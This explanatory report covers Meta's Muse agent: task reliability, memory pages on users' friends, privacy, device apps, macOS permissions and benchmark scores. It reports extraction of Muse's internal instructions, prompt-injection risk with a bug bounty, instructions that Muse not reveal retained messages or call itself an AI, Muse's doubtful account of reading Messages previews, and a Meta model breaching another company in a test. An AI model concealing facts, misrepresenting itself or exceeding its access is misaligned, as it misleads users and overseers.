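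Starting a business is a harder test of planning than an exercise plan because more of the steps depend on earlier ones. The owner has to register the company before opening its bank account, and needs the account before taking payments. Small error rates add up, as they do on a long form. If Muse gets each of 20 steps right 98% of the time, and one failure doesn't make another more likely, it will get all 20 right about 67% of the time (0.98 to the power of 20).

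Checking and retrying improve this a great deal. Suppose Muse checks each step and, if it notices a failure, retries once with the same 98% chance of success. The result then depends on how many failures it notices.

| Failures that Muse notices and retries | Chance that each step ends well | Chance that all 20 steps end well |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 67% |
| Half | 98.98% | 81% |
| 80% | 99.57% | 92% |
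| All | 99.96% | 99% |

These rates are invented, since Meta hasn't published any for Muse, but they show why the silently ignored errors in the ticket test are so worrying. An agent that catches its mistakes can still be dependable over 20 steps, but retries don't help if it doesn't notice them, so its success rate stays at 67%.

Some failures will recur no matter how often Muse retries. If a bank requires the owner to appear in person, submitting the online form again won't help. Muse should then stop and tell the owner, who loses a day but can still finish the job.

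Failures also tend to happen together. If Muse loses its login to the user's email, every step that needs the email will fail until the user signs in again. For the same average error rate, this clustering makes a perfect run more likely than 67%, but more steps fail in the runs that do go wrong.

A missed step matters much less in the exercise plan than in ticket monitoring, where a single lapse at the wrong moment loses the ticket. If Muse has a 98% chance of completing each of 52 Sunday check-ins, it has only about a 35% chance of completing them all. But on average it would miss just one in the year, and skipping one check-in won't ruin anybody's training.

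Retrying a step that involves money can lead to paying twice. If the shop's page freezes just after Muse clicks "pay" for a pair of shoes, the order may have gone through, so Muse should look for a confirmation email or check the order history before trying again. A second order would also need a new approval, so anyone who gets a second request for the same shoes should check the first order before agreeing.

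To check that monitoring is still running, users could ask Muse to send a message every morning with the time of its last successful check. If no message arrives, the monitoring has probably stopped. Muse has sometimes made things up, so comparing that time with the audit trail now and then is also worthwhile. For tickets that will sell out in minutes, an alarm is a good backup.

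## What does Muse learn about its user?

Muse learns a user's preferences, plans and relationships from their chats with it and the accounts they link. It stores its notes on the Secure VM, including a page on each person in the user's life, whether or not that person uses Muse. Users can read the notes and tell Muse to forget things. Meta promises to keep the data away from its advertising systems, but it can train its models on users' conversations unless they opt out.

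### Where the information comes from

Muse remembers things from conversations by default. Meta wrote in its launch post that Muse can act on details a person "only mentioned once", so a passing complaint about coriander could change a grocery list months later.

Connected services are off until the user links them, but an inbox can reveal far more than a chat. SiliconANGLE lists email, calendars, and financial, health and smart home apps as accounts Muse needs for its work. Muse also takes notes on what it reads in linked accounts. If someone links Gmail to find a school form, Muse may take notes on the people who wrote the other emails it opened during the search.

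It is unclear whether Muse connects to a user's Facebook and Instagram profiles by default. Social Media Today described the connection as part of Muse, while Meta wrote that people choose which apps Muse connects to. Both would be true if Muse offers the connection during setup and most people accept it. Meta's older assistant, Meta AI, personalises its replies using a person's interests, which Meta infers partly from the posts and ads they view, but Muse may not do the same.

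### A page for every friend

Karan Joshi, an AI safety researcher, extracted Muse's internal instructions and shared them with WIRED. The instructions direct Muse to keep "a page for every person in the user's life" and update the pages every hour, according to *Meta's Muse AI Has a 'Page' for Everyone in Your Life* (2026), Tech Times UK's summary of WIRED's report. TIME read the instructions itself and reached much the same conclusion in *Meta's Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026), and a Meta spokesperson didn't dispute that conclusion.

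Priya is a fictional friend of a Muse user and has never opened the app. The headings below are Muse's, but the entries are invented to fit the kinds of detail Meta asks for.

| Heading | What Muse might write about Priya |
|---|---|
| Facts | Nurse; lives in Oakland; birthday on 3 May; allergic to peanuts |
| History | A trip to Lisbon in 2024; a quarrel about money, since resolved |
| The relationship | Close; met at university; Priya usually makes the plans |
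| In common | Cooking, and a pottery class on Tuesdays |
| Open Threads | Moving to a new apartment on 12 December |
| Strengthening | Ask how the move went |

Meta instructs Muse to rely on evidence and to treat an invented detail as worse than a missing one. Muse must still judge how close two people are from what they write, and friends who see each other every day may hardly write. Carissa Véliz, who works on AI ethics at Oxford, finds such inferences concerning whether or not they are right. They can mislead Muse if they are wrong, and even when correct they may reveal something the person chose not to tell.

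Priya has little say in this. *Meta Muse AI agent raises privacy fears for non-users* (Krištopaitytė, 2026) reported that people who don't use Muse have no way to opt out. If each of Muse's 11 million users in November had mentioned 50 people, Muse would have been keeping 550 million pages, though many would describe the same person. Like an address book, these pages can record friends' birthdays and allergies. They can also record old quarrels, which few address books do, and Meta runs the computer that stores them.

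### The dinner party

Meta illustrates Muse's memory with a dinner party. Muse turns a recipe reel (a short video) the user saved on Instagram into a grocery list, suggests a menu, and remembers friends' dietary restrictions before it sends the invitations. In the table, the reel is about peanut noodles and the dinner is for six, with Priya among the guests.

| Step | What Muse has to store or look up | Whose information it is |
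|---|---|---|
| Read the recipe | The saved reel, with its ingredients and quantities | The user's |
| Work out the quantities | The number of guests, and what is already in the kitchen | Mostly the user's |
| Choose the menu | Priya's allergy, and that another guest is vegetarian | The guests' |
| Send the invitations | Names, email addresses and the date | The guests' and the user's |

Scaling the recipe from four people to six is easy, with 300 g of noodles becoming 450 g. The order of the steps matters more. If Muse writes the grocery list before it checks the guests' diets, the user will buy peanut butter for someone who can't eat it.

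Muse needs only one line of Priya's page for the dinner, the one about her allergy. This is health information that she may have mentioned in an email years ago. The quarrel about money is irrelevant to the dinner, but Muse collects it and the rest of the page in case they help with something later.

A blank is also risky with allergies, because it may only mean that nobody has mentioned one to Muse. The safest invitation would ask guests about allergies directly. It shouldn't say that the menu is nut-free because of Priya, since that would tell everyone else about her health. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology warned in Fast Company Middle East's *Meta wants its new AI agent to run your digital life* that agents could "leak sensitive medical information" with little input from users. Muse needs approval before it sends an email, so the user has a chance to catch such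 a mistake.

### Memory is not training

Muse's memory is a set of stored notes. When the user starts planning the dinner, the software can find "Priya: peanut allergy" and give it to the model along with the request. The model doesn't change, and without the note it would have no information about the allergy.

To train a model, engineers run large numbers of examples through it and adjust its internal values, often billions of them, so that it gives better answers. One chat about noodles would change these values very little and probably leave no trace of Priya, although language models do sometimes memorise text and repeat it. Nobody can delete a single sentence from a trained model the way they can delete a note.

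Axios reported that Meta can use people's queries by default, but a setting lets users turn this off. Opting out on the first day makes sense, because a later opt-out probably can't undo earlier training. Opting out shouldn't erase the allergy from Muse's notes, because Muse can keep notes without training on them.

TIME found that Muse's instructions also describe agents on many virtual machines that "teach each other through shared lessons". A lesson might be that people respond better to short reminders than to long ones. Muse is supposed to remove names and other identifying details before sharing a lesson. Meta told TIME that it uses these lessons to improve the product as a whole, and that the machines don't share them directly with one another.

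That works well for general lessons but is harder for specific ones. Anyone who knows Priya could recognise her from a lesson about an Oakland nurse who is moving in December and can't eat peanuts. Muse would have to detect that these details identify her even without her name. Meta's launch post mentions an opt-out for training but doesn't explain whether it also covers shared lessons.

### Suggestions nobody asked for

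Muse also uses its notes to make unprompted suggestions. Each night it reviews the day's conversations and tries to work out goals that the user has "not said out loud", according to TIME. For example, on 11 December it might see Priya's move on her page and suggest that the user offer to carry boxes.

According to Social Media Today, Zuckerberg's reason for this is that many people don't know what to do with AI, so it helps if the agent can suggest something. Meta is also developing a library of ideas based on how people with similar interests use Muse. These suggestions could be one of Muse's more useful features for someone who forgets birthdays or has never thought of asking software to compare insurance quotes.

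Muse also tracks which suggestions work. One example in its instructions reads, "This user responds better to short nudges after 10 PM." Knowing this could help Muse get a user to bed, but it would also be valuable to anyone trying to sell something. Alexandr Wang told Axios that Meta was exploring commerce as a source of extra revenue, though TIME didn't report any case of Muse using its notes to sell things. In *Meta's Mass Data Collection Is Not A-Muse-ing*, an analysis from the privacy advocacy group EPIC, Calli Schroeder warns that the word "agent" can wrongly suggest a duty to act in the user's best interest. Unlike a lawyer, Muse has no such duty.

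Meta has also tried to make Muse seem like a companion. It instructs Muse to pick up on inside jokes, tells it "You are becoming someone", and forbids it to call itself an AI in voice mode. In Joshi's view, "they're trying to know you like a friend, which is honestly pretty creepy". People usually tell a friend more than they would type into a search box, so a friendlier Muse will probably learn more about them.

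### When Muse seems to know too much

A tester at The Verge had a similar reaction, finding that shopping, email and trip planning mostly worked but that Muse gathered far more personal information than expected, according to AInauten's *Meta’s Muse AI works and creeps me out*, a short summary of the hands-on review. The two findings are related, since Muse can plan a better trip if it knows the traveller's budget, free dates and companions. The information can extend to notes on how people met and on "tensions and alliances" within a group of friends, according to TIME's article.

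Jason Aten, a contributing editor at Inc. Magazine, complained that Muse asked him about a conversation he was having in Messages, Apple's texting app, although he says he had never given it access to his messages. When he asked how it knew, Muse replied that it had seen "the notification previews, not your message history". It had no good answer when he asked how it was receiving the previews. *Meta AI for Mac and Muse* (Tsai, 2026) quotes this account from The Verge's Terrence O'Brien, and the quoted passage includes no reply from Meta.

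Muse's explanation could be true. If its Mac app has permission to see the screen, it might be able to read notification previews, which show the first line or two of a message when it arrives. But a language model can produce a plausible explanation of its own behaviour without any record of the real cause, so Muse's answer is weak evidence. Even if the explanation was right, most people who refuse an app access to their messages would expect the refusal to cover previews too.

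### Checking, correcting and forgetting

Users can read Muse's notes in its file browser or ask for a copy of the files. Meta executive David Singleton wrote that the company wants people to be able to see what Muse writes "while it thinks about how to serve you better". TIME doubted that most users know they can read the notes, and most probably don't, since Muse is aimed at people who have never configured an agent.

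Users can correct a mistake in the chat, for example by telling Muse that Priya is allergic to cashews, not peanuts, and then open her page to check that it has changed. They can also delete all of Muse's memories or disconnect a service.

They can also ask Muse to forget one particular thing. In its launch post, Meta promises this for "specific things it's learned" but doesn't list what Muse deletes. The table is based on that promise and TIME's findings. The last three rows also rely on what is likely given how Muse stores data.

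| Where the fact is | Does "forget" remove it? |
|---|---|
| Muse's notes about the user or a friend | It should |
| The chat message in which the user mentioned it | Not necessarily |
| An email in the user's Gmail account | Probably not, unless the user deletes the email |
| The notes kept by a friend's Muse | No, because each Muse has its own virtual machine |
| A model that Meta has already trained on the chat | Probably not |

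Meta instructs Muse not to tell users that the original message may still be visible. This is hard to defend, even though the distinction between chat history and memory is reasonable, because someone who asks Muse to forget a diagnosis will probably assume the message is gone too.

A forgotten fact might also come back. If the email about Priya's allergy is still in a linked account, Muse could read it again and add the allergy to her page at the next hourly update. Anyone who wants a fact permanently removed should also delete the message or email it came from, and check the page again a day later.

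### What Meta promises, and what it can still do

Meta's promise about advertising covers a person's conversations with Muse and the data on their virtual machine, but not what they do elsewhere. Saving the noodle reel is activity on Instagram, so an ad for a wok the next day wouldn't show that Muse had passed anything on. Meta could also change the promise, since it is a company policy.

Staff access depends on policy too. As described earlier, Meta could technically look inside a Secure VM, but its rules forbid it.

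These promises also don't help if the information gets out some other way. On 20 October, *Meta's Muse AI Agent Caught Leaking Users' Intimate Personal Information* (Wilkins, 2026) reported that Muse was exposing sensitive chat logs to the public and that seeing them took no hacking skill. Prompt injection is another danger, because an attacker who takes control of Muse may find years of personal information about the user already sorted under headings. Meta offers outside researchers up to $130,000 for demonstrating such an attack on a single user.

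### Has Meta released the Confidential VM?

Meta had not released the Confidential VM by 6 October, when TIME reported that the option was "not yet available". No release has been confirmed since, and Meta's own deadline is the end of December.

The design would use a technical barrier instead of a rule against looking. Each virtual machine would run in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer meant to keep even the computer's owner from reading what is inside. The key would stay on the user's device. Moxie Marlinspike, who created the encrypted messaging app Signal, worked on the design with Meta.

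Users would also need a way to check that Meta was running the software it promised. WIRED saw a draft of the technical paper and reported, in an article that Fast Feed reposted, that Meta will let selected security firms audit the source code. WIRED also reported that Meta will publish the finished programs and a transparency log, a public record people can use to check what their Muse is connecting to. If Meta secretly switched to a version that copied people's notes, that version shouldn't match the published one.

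Even then, the encryption would protect only the data that stays inside Muse. A shop would still see the delivery address, Google would still hold the emails, and Priya's friends would still read whatever Muse put in the invitation. The user would also have to keep the key safe, because if Meta really has no copy, it may not be able to recover the notes if the user loses their phone.

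## What can Muse do on an iPhone, in WhatsApp and on a Mac?

Muse does much the same work on an iPhone, in WhatsApp and on a Mac, because the agent always runs on the Secure VM in Meta's cloud. The iPhone app and WhatsApp are mainly ways to send it requests and approve what it does. The Mac app, which came out about ten days after the launch, can also work with the files, messages, notes, calendar and mail on the user's computer.

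| | How the user talks to Muse | What it can reach on the device | How approvals appear | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone | Text thread; voice since early November | Data the user lets the app read, such as Apple Health | A notification, then a request in the chat | Control of other apps |
| WhatsApp | A chat, as with any contact | Only what the user sends it | Probably as a message in the chat | The user's other chats |
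| Mac | A chat window | Files, notes, calendar, mail and, with extra permission, Messages | A prompt before it deletes a file or sends a message | A way to open up only part of the disk to it |
| Android | As on an iPhone | Data the user lets the app read | As on an iPhone | Control of other apps, most likely |
| Web (muse.ai) | A chat in the browser | Files the user uploads | A request in the chat | The computer's own files and apps |

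The WhatsApp approvals and most of the Android and web entries are inferences from how Muse works elsewhere.

### On an iPhone

Axios describes the app as looking like a text thread. Users can pick the agent's name, avatar and writing style, but these change only its manner, not its access to the user's email. Hall (2026) noted in *Meta's new Muse AI agent app overtakes ChatGPT as top iPhone app* that SpaceXAI's Grok Bot also presents its agent as a character in a casual chat, while OpenAI and Anthropic have mostly added agents to their existing apps.

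Muse requires iOS 18 or later, according to iClarified's *Meta Launches Muse, a Personal AI Agent That Handles Everyday Tasks* (2026). Most of the work happens in Meta's cloud, so an old iPhone that meets this requirement should work about as well as a new one.

Apple's system also limits what Muse could do on the phone. By default, an iPhone app can't read another app's data, a restriction called sandboxing (Nellis, 2026, *Apple says it will flag AI requests for Mac data*). So Muse can't open the Messages app to read a conversation, or tap through a taxi app to order a car. It can read a Gmail inbox without using the phone's Mail app because the user has linked the Gmail account to the Secure VM.

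iPhone apps can request access to data such as photos, contacts or location. Muse's connection to Apple Health presumably works this way, with the app reading the data on the phone and sending it to the cloud. Users choose which health categories an app may read, and Apple doesn't tell the app if they refuse one. If someone forgets to share workouts, Muse will receive no record of their runs and may respond as if they had stopped training.

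Apple's new Siri, released in September, is less restricted on the phone than Muse. It can edit photos and use what is on the screen as context, according to Hall. For now, Siri is the better choice for tasks inside the phone, while Muse is better for tasks that involve several websites.

Meta released an iPad version of Muse on 7 October, along with connections to work tools such as Dropbox, Notion, Zoom and QuickBooks (Hall, 2026, *Meta launches Muse for iPad following weeks as the top iPhone app*). These connections belong to the user's agent in the cloud, so they should also work when the user writes to it from another device.

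### The App Store ranking

Muse had about 83,000 American downloads on iOS by 11 September, according to *Meta’s Muse AI assistant tops 83,000 US iOS downloads after launch* (Sunil, 2026). It started at number two among free iPhone apps in the United States and had replaced ChatGPT at number one by 18 September. It was still first on 22 September, when Revell (2026) wrote *Meta's Muse becomes App Store's hottest download*, and on 7 October, when the iPad version came out.

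The streaming app Kick briefly overtook Muse on 19 October, but Muse was back in first place the next day, according to 财联社's *Muse持续“霸榜”，上线头40天美国下载量超1000万* (2026), a Chinese financial news report based on estimates by the research firm Sensor Tower. Muse therefore spent about a month in first place with one known interruption. By then it had 10.9 million downloads, 10.2 million of them in the United States.

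Some of this success came from advertising. Sensor Tower estimated that 39% of Meta's advertising spending in October went to promoting Muse, up from 23% in September. The chart also mostly reflects new downloads, so a heavily advertised app can rank first even if people soon stop using it.

The same report has better evidence that people found Muse useful. In the United States, 30% of new users were active after seven days and 23% after fourteen, compared with averages of 19% and 16% for rival AI apps. That is a good result for an app that attracted so many curious people, although more than three-quarters of new users weren't using it two weeks later. The figures may understate Muse's use a little, since it can work without the app open and some people reach it through WhatsApp.

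### In WhatsApp

Meta compares using Muse in WhatsApp to messaging another person, but its launch post doesn't list the steps for starting a chat. A new user presumably has to create a Muse account and connect it to their WhatsApp number, because Muse has to match the chat to the right virtual computer and linked accounts. After that, they can send a message like "Move my dentist appointment to Thursday if I'm free".

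Muse can also do its usual jobs, such as sending email and booking travel, from WhatsApp (Miranda, 2026, *Meta lanza Muse, un agente de IA que trabaja por ti*). It is probably easiest to link accounts in the Muse app and then use WhatsApp for everyday requests.

Some steps are hard to do in a WhatsApp chat. A user who wants to watch Muse's browser, or take over to solve a CAPTCHA, will probably have to open the app or a web page. Replying "yes" in the chat can't complete a purchase, because Link requires a fingerprint or face check. Passwords also need to be entered outside the chat, for example through the secure link that the PYMNTS tester used.

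Muse doesn't seem able to see the user's other WhatsApp chats. The best evidence is the test described earlier, in which it couldn't read a Girl Scouts discussion. The user can get around this by copying a message into the chat with Muse. If a parent pastes in "Can everyone bring $12 and a packed lunch on Saturday?", Muse can add the money and the lunch to a reminder. But this shares with Muse something another person wrote for the group, so it's considerate to paste only the part Muse needs.

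The chat with Muse is also less private than a chat between two people. WhatsApp encrypts personal messages end to end, so only the sender's and recipient's devices can read them, and Meta can't. Messages to Muse go to a program on a computer that Meta runs. Encryption can protect them on the way there, but Muse has to read them to act on them.

| | A chat between two people | A chat with Muse |
|---|---|---|
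| Who can read the messages | The two people | The user and Muse |
| Could Meta read them? | No, because it doesn't have the keys | Technically yes, though its policy generally forbids it |
| Could Meta train AI on them? | Not unless one of the two shares them with its AI | Yes, unless the user opts out |
| Does deleting a message remove all trace of it? | Not if the other person has kept a copy | Probably not, because Muse may have taken a note |

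This is no worse than using Muse in its own app, but the chat sits in the same list as conversations with family and friends, so people may assume it has the same protection. If Meta releases the Confidential VM as promised, it would bring the Muse chat closer to a private one.

### On a Mac

Reports of the Mac app appeared on 18 September, and Hall dates its release to 17 September. People download it from Meta's website instead of Apple's App Store. Apple requires Mac apps in its store to run in a sandbox, which would make some of Muse's work on a Mac difficult.

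Muse's jobs on a Mac include sorting folders, summarising saved notes and chats, and completing half-finished forms with information from local documents, according to *Meta Launches Muse on macOS to Take on Apple Intelligence* (Qureshi, 2026). Muse works with the Mac's own notes, messages, mail and calendar apps. It can keep working in the background after the user closes the window, although it presumably can't open a file on a Mac that is switched off.

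Suppose a tenant writes, "Find the signed copy of my lease and email it to my landlord." Based on the abilities that Meta has described, the job should go roughly like this:

1. Muse searches the folders it may read and finds a draft, a final version and a scan.
2. It opens all three and sees that only the scan has signatures.
3. It finds the landlord's address in an old email.
4. It writes a short message in Mail and attaches the scan.
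5. It asks the tenant for approval to send the message.
6. The tenant checks the address, opens the attachment and approves.

In the iPhone app or in WhatsApp, Muse couldn't search the Mac's disk in this way. It could find the lease only if a copy was in a linked account, such as Gmail or Dropbox. Otherwise, the tenant would have to do most of the work by finding the file and sending it to Muse.

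The scan could be of an earlier lease, so it is worth taking a few seconds to open the attachment before approving. To find the lease, Muse may also read other files in the same folder, such as tax returns and medical letters, which the tenant may not expect. The contents of those files probably pass through the Secure VM.

Miranda (2026) pointed out in *Meta lleva su IA a tu Mac* that Meta hadn't explained how it controls what Muse does on the Mac itself. In the cloud, Sentinel checks everything before it reaches the internet. But moving a file between folders involves no internet traffic, so something else has to catch mistakes there. According to Qureshi, Muse asks before it deletes a file, but it may not ask before it renames or moves 800 of them. It is safer to make a backup and ask Muse to list the changes before it sorts a folder.

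### Which macOS permissions Muse needs

Press reports name only the first two permissions in the table. The others are inferences from how macOS normally protects each kind of data.

| Permission | What it allows | Does Muse need it? |
|---|---|---|
| Full Disk Access | Reading almost everything on the Mac, including mail, messages and browsing history | Optional, but required for Messages |
| Messages connector, a switch in Muse itself | Reading conversations in Apple's Messages app | Only for Messages |
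| Files and Folders | Opening the Desktop, Documents and Downloads folders | Probably, to find the lease |
| Calendars | Reading and changing events | Probably, for calendar jobs |
| Automation | Controlling another app, such as Mail or Notes | Probably, to write the email in Mail |
| Screen Recording and Accessibility | Seeing other windows, and clicking or typing in them | Unconfirmed |

Full Disk Access is by far the broadest of these permissions. Tsai (2026), in *Unspecified Full Disk Access Screw Tightening*, explains that users have to find it deep in System Settings and add the app to a list themselves. Tsai, who develops Mac software, complains that it is all or nothing. A spam filter that needs only the user's mail also gets their messages and browsing history, and the user cannot see afterwards what the app read.

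Jason Aten, whose complaint that Muse brought up a private conversation from Messages was described earlier, told readers of Inc. that he hadn't enabled Full Disk Access. Meta spokesperson Andy Stone replied that Muse can't read Messages unless the user turns on both Full Disk Access and the Messages connector, Nellis reported. Heer (2026), who found the story confusing, writes in *Apple Says It Will Further Lock Down MacOS* that Aten says he had "explicitly declined" to connect Messages but later found it enabled in Muse's settings.

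macOS protects the Messages database, so if Muse read the database, Full Disk Access was almost certainly on. Aten could have granted it during setup without realising how much it covered. That wouldn't explain the connector, though, because Meta controls that switch and only Meta's records could show who turned it on. Muse's own explanation, that it had seen notification previews, would involve neither setting.

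On 2 October, Apple announced that it would add controls so that people can grant Full Disk Access only through "very explicit user action". It gave AI agents as a reason and warned that such access can also compromise the privacy of the people a user talks to. In *Apple Is Going to Further Tighten the Screws on Full Disk Access*, Gruber (2026) hopes that experienced users will still be able to grant access after accepting a scary warning. A clearer warning would help people like Aten, but it wouldn't fix Tsai's complaint, because someone who wants Muse to read one conversation would still have to give it access to the whole disk.

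A security researcher disclosed a serious flaw in Muse's Mac app on 21 September, and Meta fixed it within a day, according to Columbus (2026), in *Meta patched Muse’s zero-day, but security teams still lack visibility*.

### The other Meta app for Mac

Meta had already released a Mac app for Meta AI, its chat assistant, in August. Users could attach another window to a conversation, and the app would read the visible text and take a screenshot for the next question. Hall called this "context gathering rather than computer control" in *Meta AI is now available as a more capable desktop app*.

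A tenant with a lease open on the screen could ask the Meta AI app what the pet clause means, but the app couldn't search the disk for the signed copy or send it to the landlord. The app needed the Screen Recording and Accessibility permissions to read the window. Reports of those permissions are about Meta AI and don't show that Muse uses them.

### Watches have arrived, but AI glasses haven't

Muse reached the Apple Watch on 9 November. The wearer can type or dictate a message to Muse, or call it (MacRumors' *Meta's Muse AI Agent Comes to Apple Watch*, 2026). It came to watches running Google's Wear OS two days later. The Wear OS app is a remote control for giving Muse instructions and approving tasks, and it still needs a phone, according to Mehta (2026), in *Your Wear OS watch can now run Meta’s Muse AI agent*.

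Muse still doesn't work on Meta's AI glasses. Meta again announced plans to add it at its Connect conference on 23 September, as Shanklin (2026) reported in *Meta's Muse AI agent is coming to its AI glasses*. It promised to do so within the coming months, and repeated that promise in December. People would be able to give Muse a job while their phone stays in their pocket, as Heaney (2026) describes in *Meta's Smart Glasses Are Getting Its 'Muse' AI Agent*. That should suit questions and reminders, but for a purchase people will probably have to take out their phone for Link's check.

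## How well can Muse code and operate a computer?

Muse Spark 1.3, the model that ran Muse at launch, is strong at coding, and it matched or beat two leading rivals in Meta's tests. On a hard test of computer use, it fully completed only 32% of the tasks, though neither rival did better. Ordinary users can ask Muse for documents, web pages and small programs in the chat, while programmers have a separate tool, Muse Code. Meta released a stronger model, Muse Wonder, in October and promised to bring it to Muse, but it's unclear whether Meta has done so.

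### Meta's scores for Muse Spark 1.3

Meta released the model on 2 September 2026 and compared it with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The scores below come from Meta's developer page, *Muse Spark 1.3*, and are percentages, except for GDPVal-AA, which is a rating. The descriptions of success for DeepSWE and AutomationBench are inferences from how such tests usually work.

| Test | What the AI has to do | What counts as success | Muse Spark 1.3 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Opus 5 |
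|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Finish technical jobs in a terminal | Automatic checks pass | 88.8 | 88.8 | 86.7 |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | Make long, complicated changes to software | The changed program passes its tests | 75.4 | 73.0 | 74.0 |
| SWEAtlas CodeBase QnA | Explain how a large program works | The answer covers the points on a checklist | 59.4 | 53.5 | 52.7 |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operate a computer through its screen | The whole task is done | 32.0 | 27.3 | 31.4 |
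| AutomationBench | Carry out a business process from start to finish | The right changes are in place at the end | 49.6 | 46.7 | 50.3 |
| DeepSearchQA | Research a question across many web pages | The answer is correct and complete | 90.3 | 93.1 | 90.4 |
| GDPVal-AA v2 | Produce work such as reports and spreadsheets | Graders prefer it to other models' work | 1754 | 1710 | 1824 |
| MRCR, 512,000 to 1 million tokens | Find one passage among similar ones in a very long text | It reproduces the right passage | 98.1 | 73.8 | Not given |

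The coding results are very close. Muse Spark's lead over Opus 5 on DeepSWE is 1.4 points, which few people would notice in practice.

Its lead in searching long texts is much larger. i-SCOOP's *Meta Muse Spark 1.3 makes agentic coding cheaper and more reliable* calls this the most important number for people who give a model an entire codebase or a long record of an agent's work. It should also help with long jobs in Muse. But finding a passage on request is easier than remembering to act on it, so a model that can quote the user's $80 limit may still ignore it 200 steps later.

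Opus 5 did better than Muse Spark on most of the agent tests. It leads by 70 points on GDPVal-AA, which uses chess-style ratings, so graders would prefer its work to Muse Spark's about 60% of the time. On Meta's own test of following instructions, Muse Spark scored 57.8%, the lowest of the three models, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 60.5%.

### Computer use

OSWorld is the closest of these tests to what Muse does in its browser. Meta reports that Muse Spark 1.3 scored 66.9% with partial credit for unfinished tasks, but 32.0% when only fully completed tasks counted.

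A model that copies figures from a PDF into a spreadsheet and makes a chart as asked, but saves the file in the wrong folder, would get partial credit. Many users would be happy with that result because they could move the file themselves. But a partly completed hotel booking is useless, so the 32% figure is more relevant for bookings and purchases.

It is also improving quickly. Muse Spark 1.2, which Meta had released four weeks earlier, completed 17.9% of the tasks. Some of the gain may come from more reasoning time, since Meta tested 1.3 at its "max" setting and 1.2 one level lower.

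Meta trained Muse Spark 1.1, the July version, to choose between operating the screen directly and writing a script, a short program that does the work automatically, according to *Meta Sparks A Price War*. Renaming 300 holiday photos on screen might take 900 clicks and keystrokes, while a ten-line script can do it in a second. Clicking is simpler for a single photo. The model can also issue several actions at once, so it could fill in five boxes on a form before looking at the screen again.

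If the script misreads the dates, though, it will quickly give all 300 photos the wrong names, so it is best to try it on copies first.

### How far the scores apply to Muse

People couldn't use the "max" setting when the model came out, but Meta said in *Introducing Muse Spark 1.3* (2026) that it would follow after more safety testing. Meta had reason to be careful. Axios reported that one of Meta's models had breached another company during a test after a contractor gave it internet access. It isn't clear which setting Muse used when it launched six days after the model came out. More reasoning uses more tokens, so a service with a large free tier may well use a cheaper setting.

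Meta's table also leaves out Google's models and Anthropic's Fable, which Anthropic updated that same week. Alexandr Wang called Muse Spark 1.3 "very competitive with frontier models", which is fair for the two rivals in the table. *Meta Sparks A Price War*, an outside source, describes version 1.1 as particularly good at using tools but only average at agentic coding, and a tier below the best models overall. Versions 1.2 and 1.3 are much better, at least by Meta's own figures.

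There is also some doubt about whether Muse Spark does all the work. A developer who had Muse build a website in September looked through the logs on the Secure VM, where Muse records the model behind each session. Almost every session had run on Avocado, which is presumably Meta's internal name for Muse Spark. On 21 September, however, one helper agent had used something called "azure/muse-special", according to James (2026), in *Is Meta’s Muse secretly running an OpenAI model?*

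James's best guess is that this was an OpenAI model running on Microsoft's Azure cloud, because the session's records were in a format that OpenAI uses. Muse's software also lists models from Anthropic and Moonshot, the Chinese company behind Kimi, but a listed model isn't necessarily in use. One session in one person's logs isn't enough to conclude that Muse relies on OpenAI, and it may have been an experiment. Still, Meta chooses the model on its own servers and can change it without telling users, so a benchmark score for Muse Spark is only a guide to what Muse will do on a given day.

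### What people can make in a chat

Suppose the coach of a children's football team wants a driving rota for 12 matches. Each match needs two drivers, and eight families share the work, so each family should drive three times. Muse could find the dates each family can't do in the coach's email, then write a script that tries different rotas until one fits. It would run the script in the Secure VM's terminal and save the result as a spreadsheet, so the coach wouldn't have to see the code.

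The script is useful here because it can count each family's trips. A language model that writes the rota directly might easily give one family four trips and another two. The coach can check the result by asking for each family's total.

This example is based on Muse's known abilities. The table shows how much evidence there is for each kind of result.

| What the user asks for | Evidence from around the launch | How the user gets or runs it |
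|---|---|---|
| A report or PDF | Meta published reports made by Muse Spark 1.3, but not in Muse | Ask Muse for the file |
| A spreadsheet | Likely, because Muse can write and run a script that makes one | Ask Muse for the file |
| A website | James had Muse build one in September | Open the files in a browser; it is unclear whether Muse can put them online |
| A small app | Meta showed an interactive prototype made by Muse Spark, but not in Muse | Simple ones should run in a browser |
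| A script for another task | Muse has a terminal and can write programs there | Muse runs it on the Secure VM |

Meta's samples for Muse Spark 1.3 are ambitious tasks. In one, the model acts as a mechanical engineer at a small aerospace firm. It is given airflow simulation results and a 3D wing design, and must write a six-section report with tables and recommendations for a better design. In another, it must fix mistakes in the bass part of a demo song without losing the song's rough 1970s sound. Meta chose these examples, so they are probably better than the model's average work, but they suggest that it could easily make a football rota.

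The coach can open a web page on a laptop as soon as Muse has made it, but the other parents can't see it until a hosting company puts it online. If the coach has an account with such a company and approves, Muse could try to set this up in its browser, though no published test confirms that it could do this at launch. Emailing the spreadsheet is simpler and safer, because a public page would tell strangers where the children will be every Saturday.

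### Muse Code

Muse Code is for professional programmers and others who can use a terminal. Meta released it in beta on 5 August 2026 for macOS and Linux. According to *Meta launches Muse Code AI coding agent for macOS and Linux* (Hall, 2026), it can plan changes to a large codebase, write them, test the results and run several agents in the background. It keeps a log of its edits and approvals so it can resume after a crash. At launch it had no graphical app, unlike its rivals Codex and Claude Code. It has since left beta and added Windows support. Its two main plans, Power and Maximum, have the same names as Muse's but cost $50 and $200 a month, compared with $20 and $100 for Muse.

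### Why a good score doesn't get a table booked

Testers control the computer a benchmark runs on. The model usually has all the accounts it needs, no CAPTCHA appears, and the pages stay the same so that testers can compare models. They also try to make sure that every task is possible. None of this is true of a live booking site. Even with a perfect score on OSWorld, Muse couldn't get past Amazon's block, and a purchase would still fail if the user missed the approval request.

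To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a site lets Muse in 70% of the time, the login works 80% of the time, the user approves in time 90% of the time, and Muse operates the page correctly 90% of the time. If these are independent, Muse completes about 45% of its errands. A model that operates the page correctly 99% of the time would raise this only to about 50%. If sites instead let the original model in 95% of the time, it would complete about 62%.

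This fits the three failed errands in the PYMNTS test described earlier. Meta may therefore gain more from agreements with companies like Shopify than from raising Muse's benchmark scores by a few more points.

Live tasks can also be easier than tests. OSWorld 2.0 is meant to be hard, while many errands are simple, and the user can help by solving a CAPTCHA or answering a question. Muse may well complete more than 32% of what people ask it to do in its browser.

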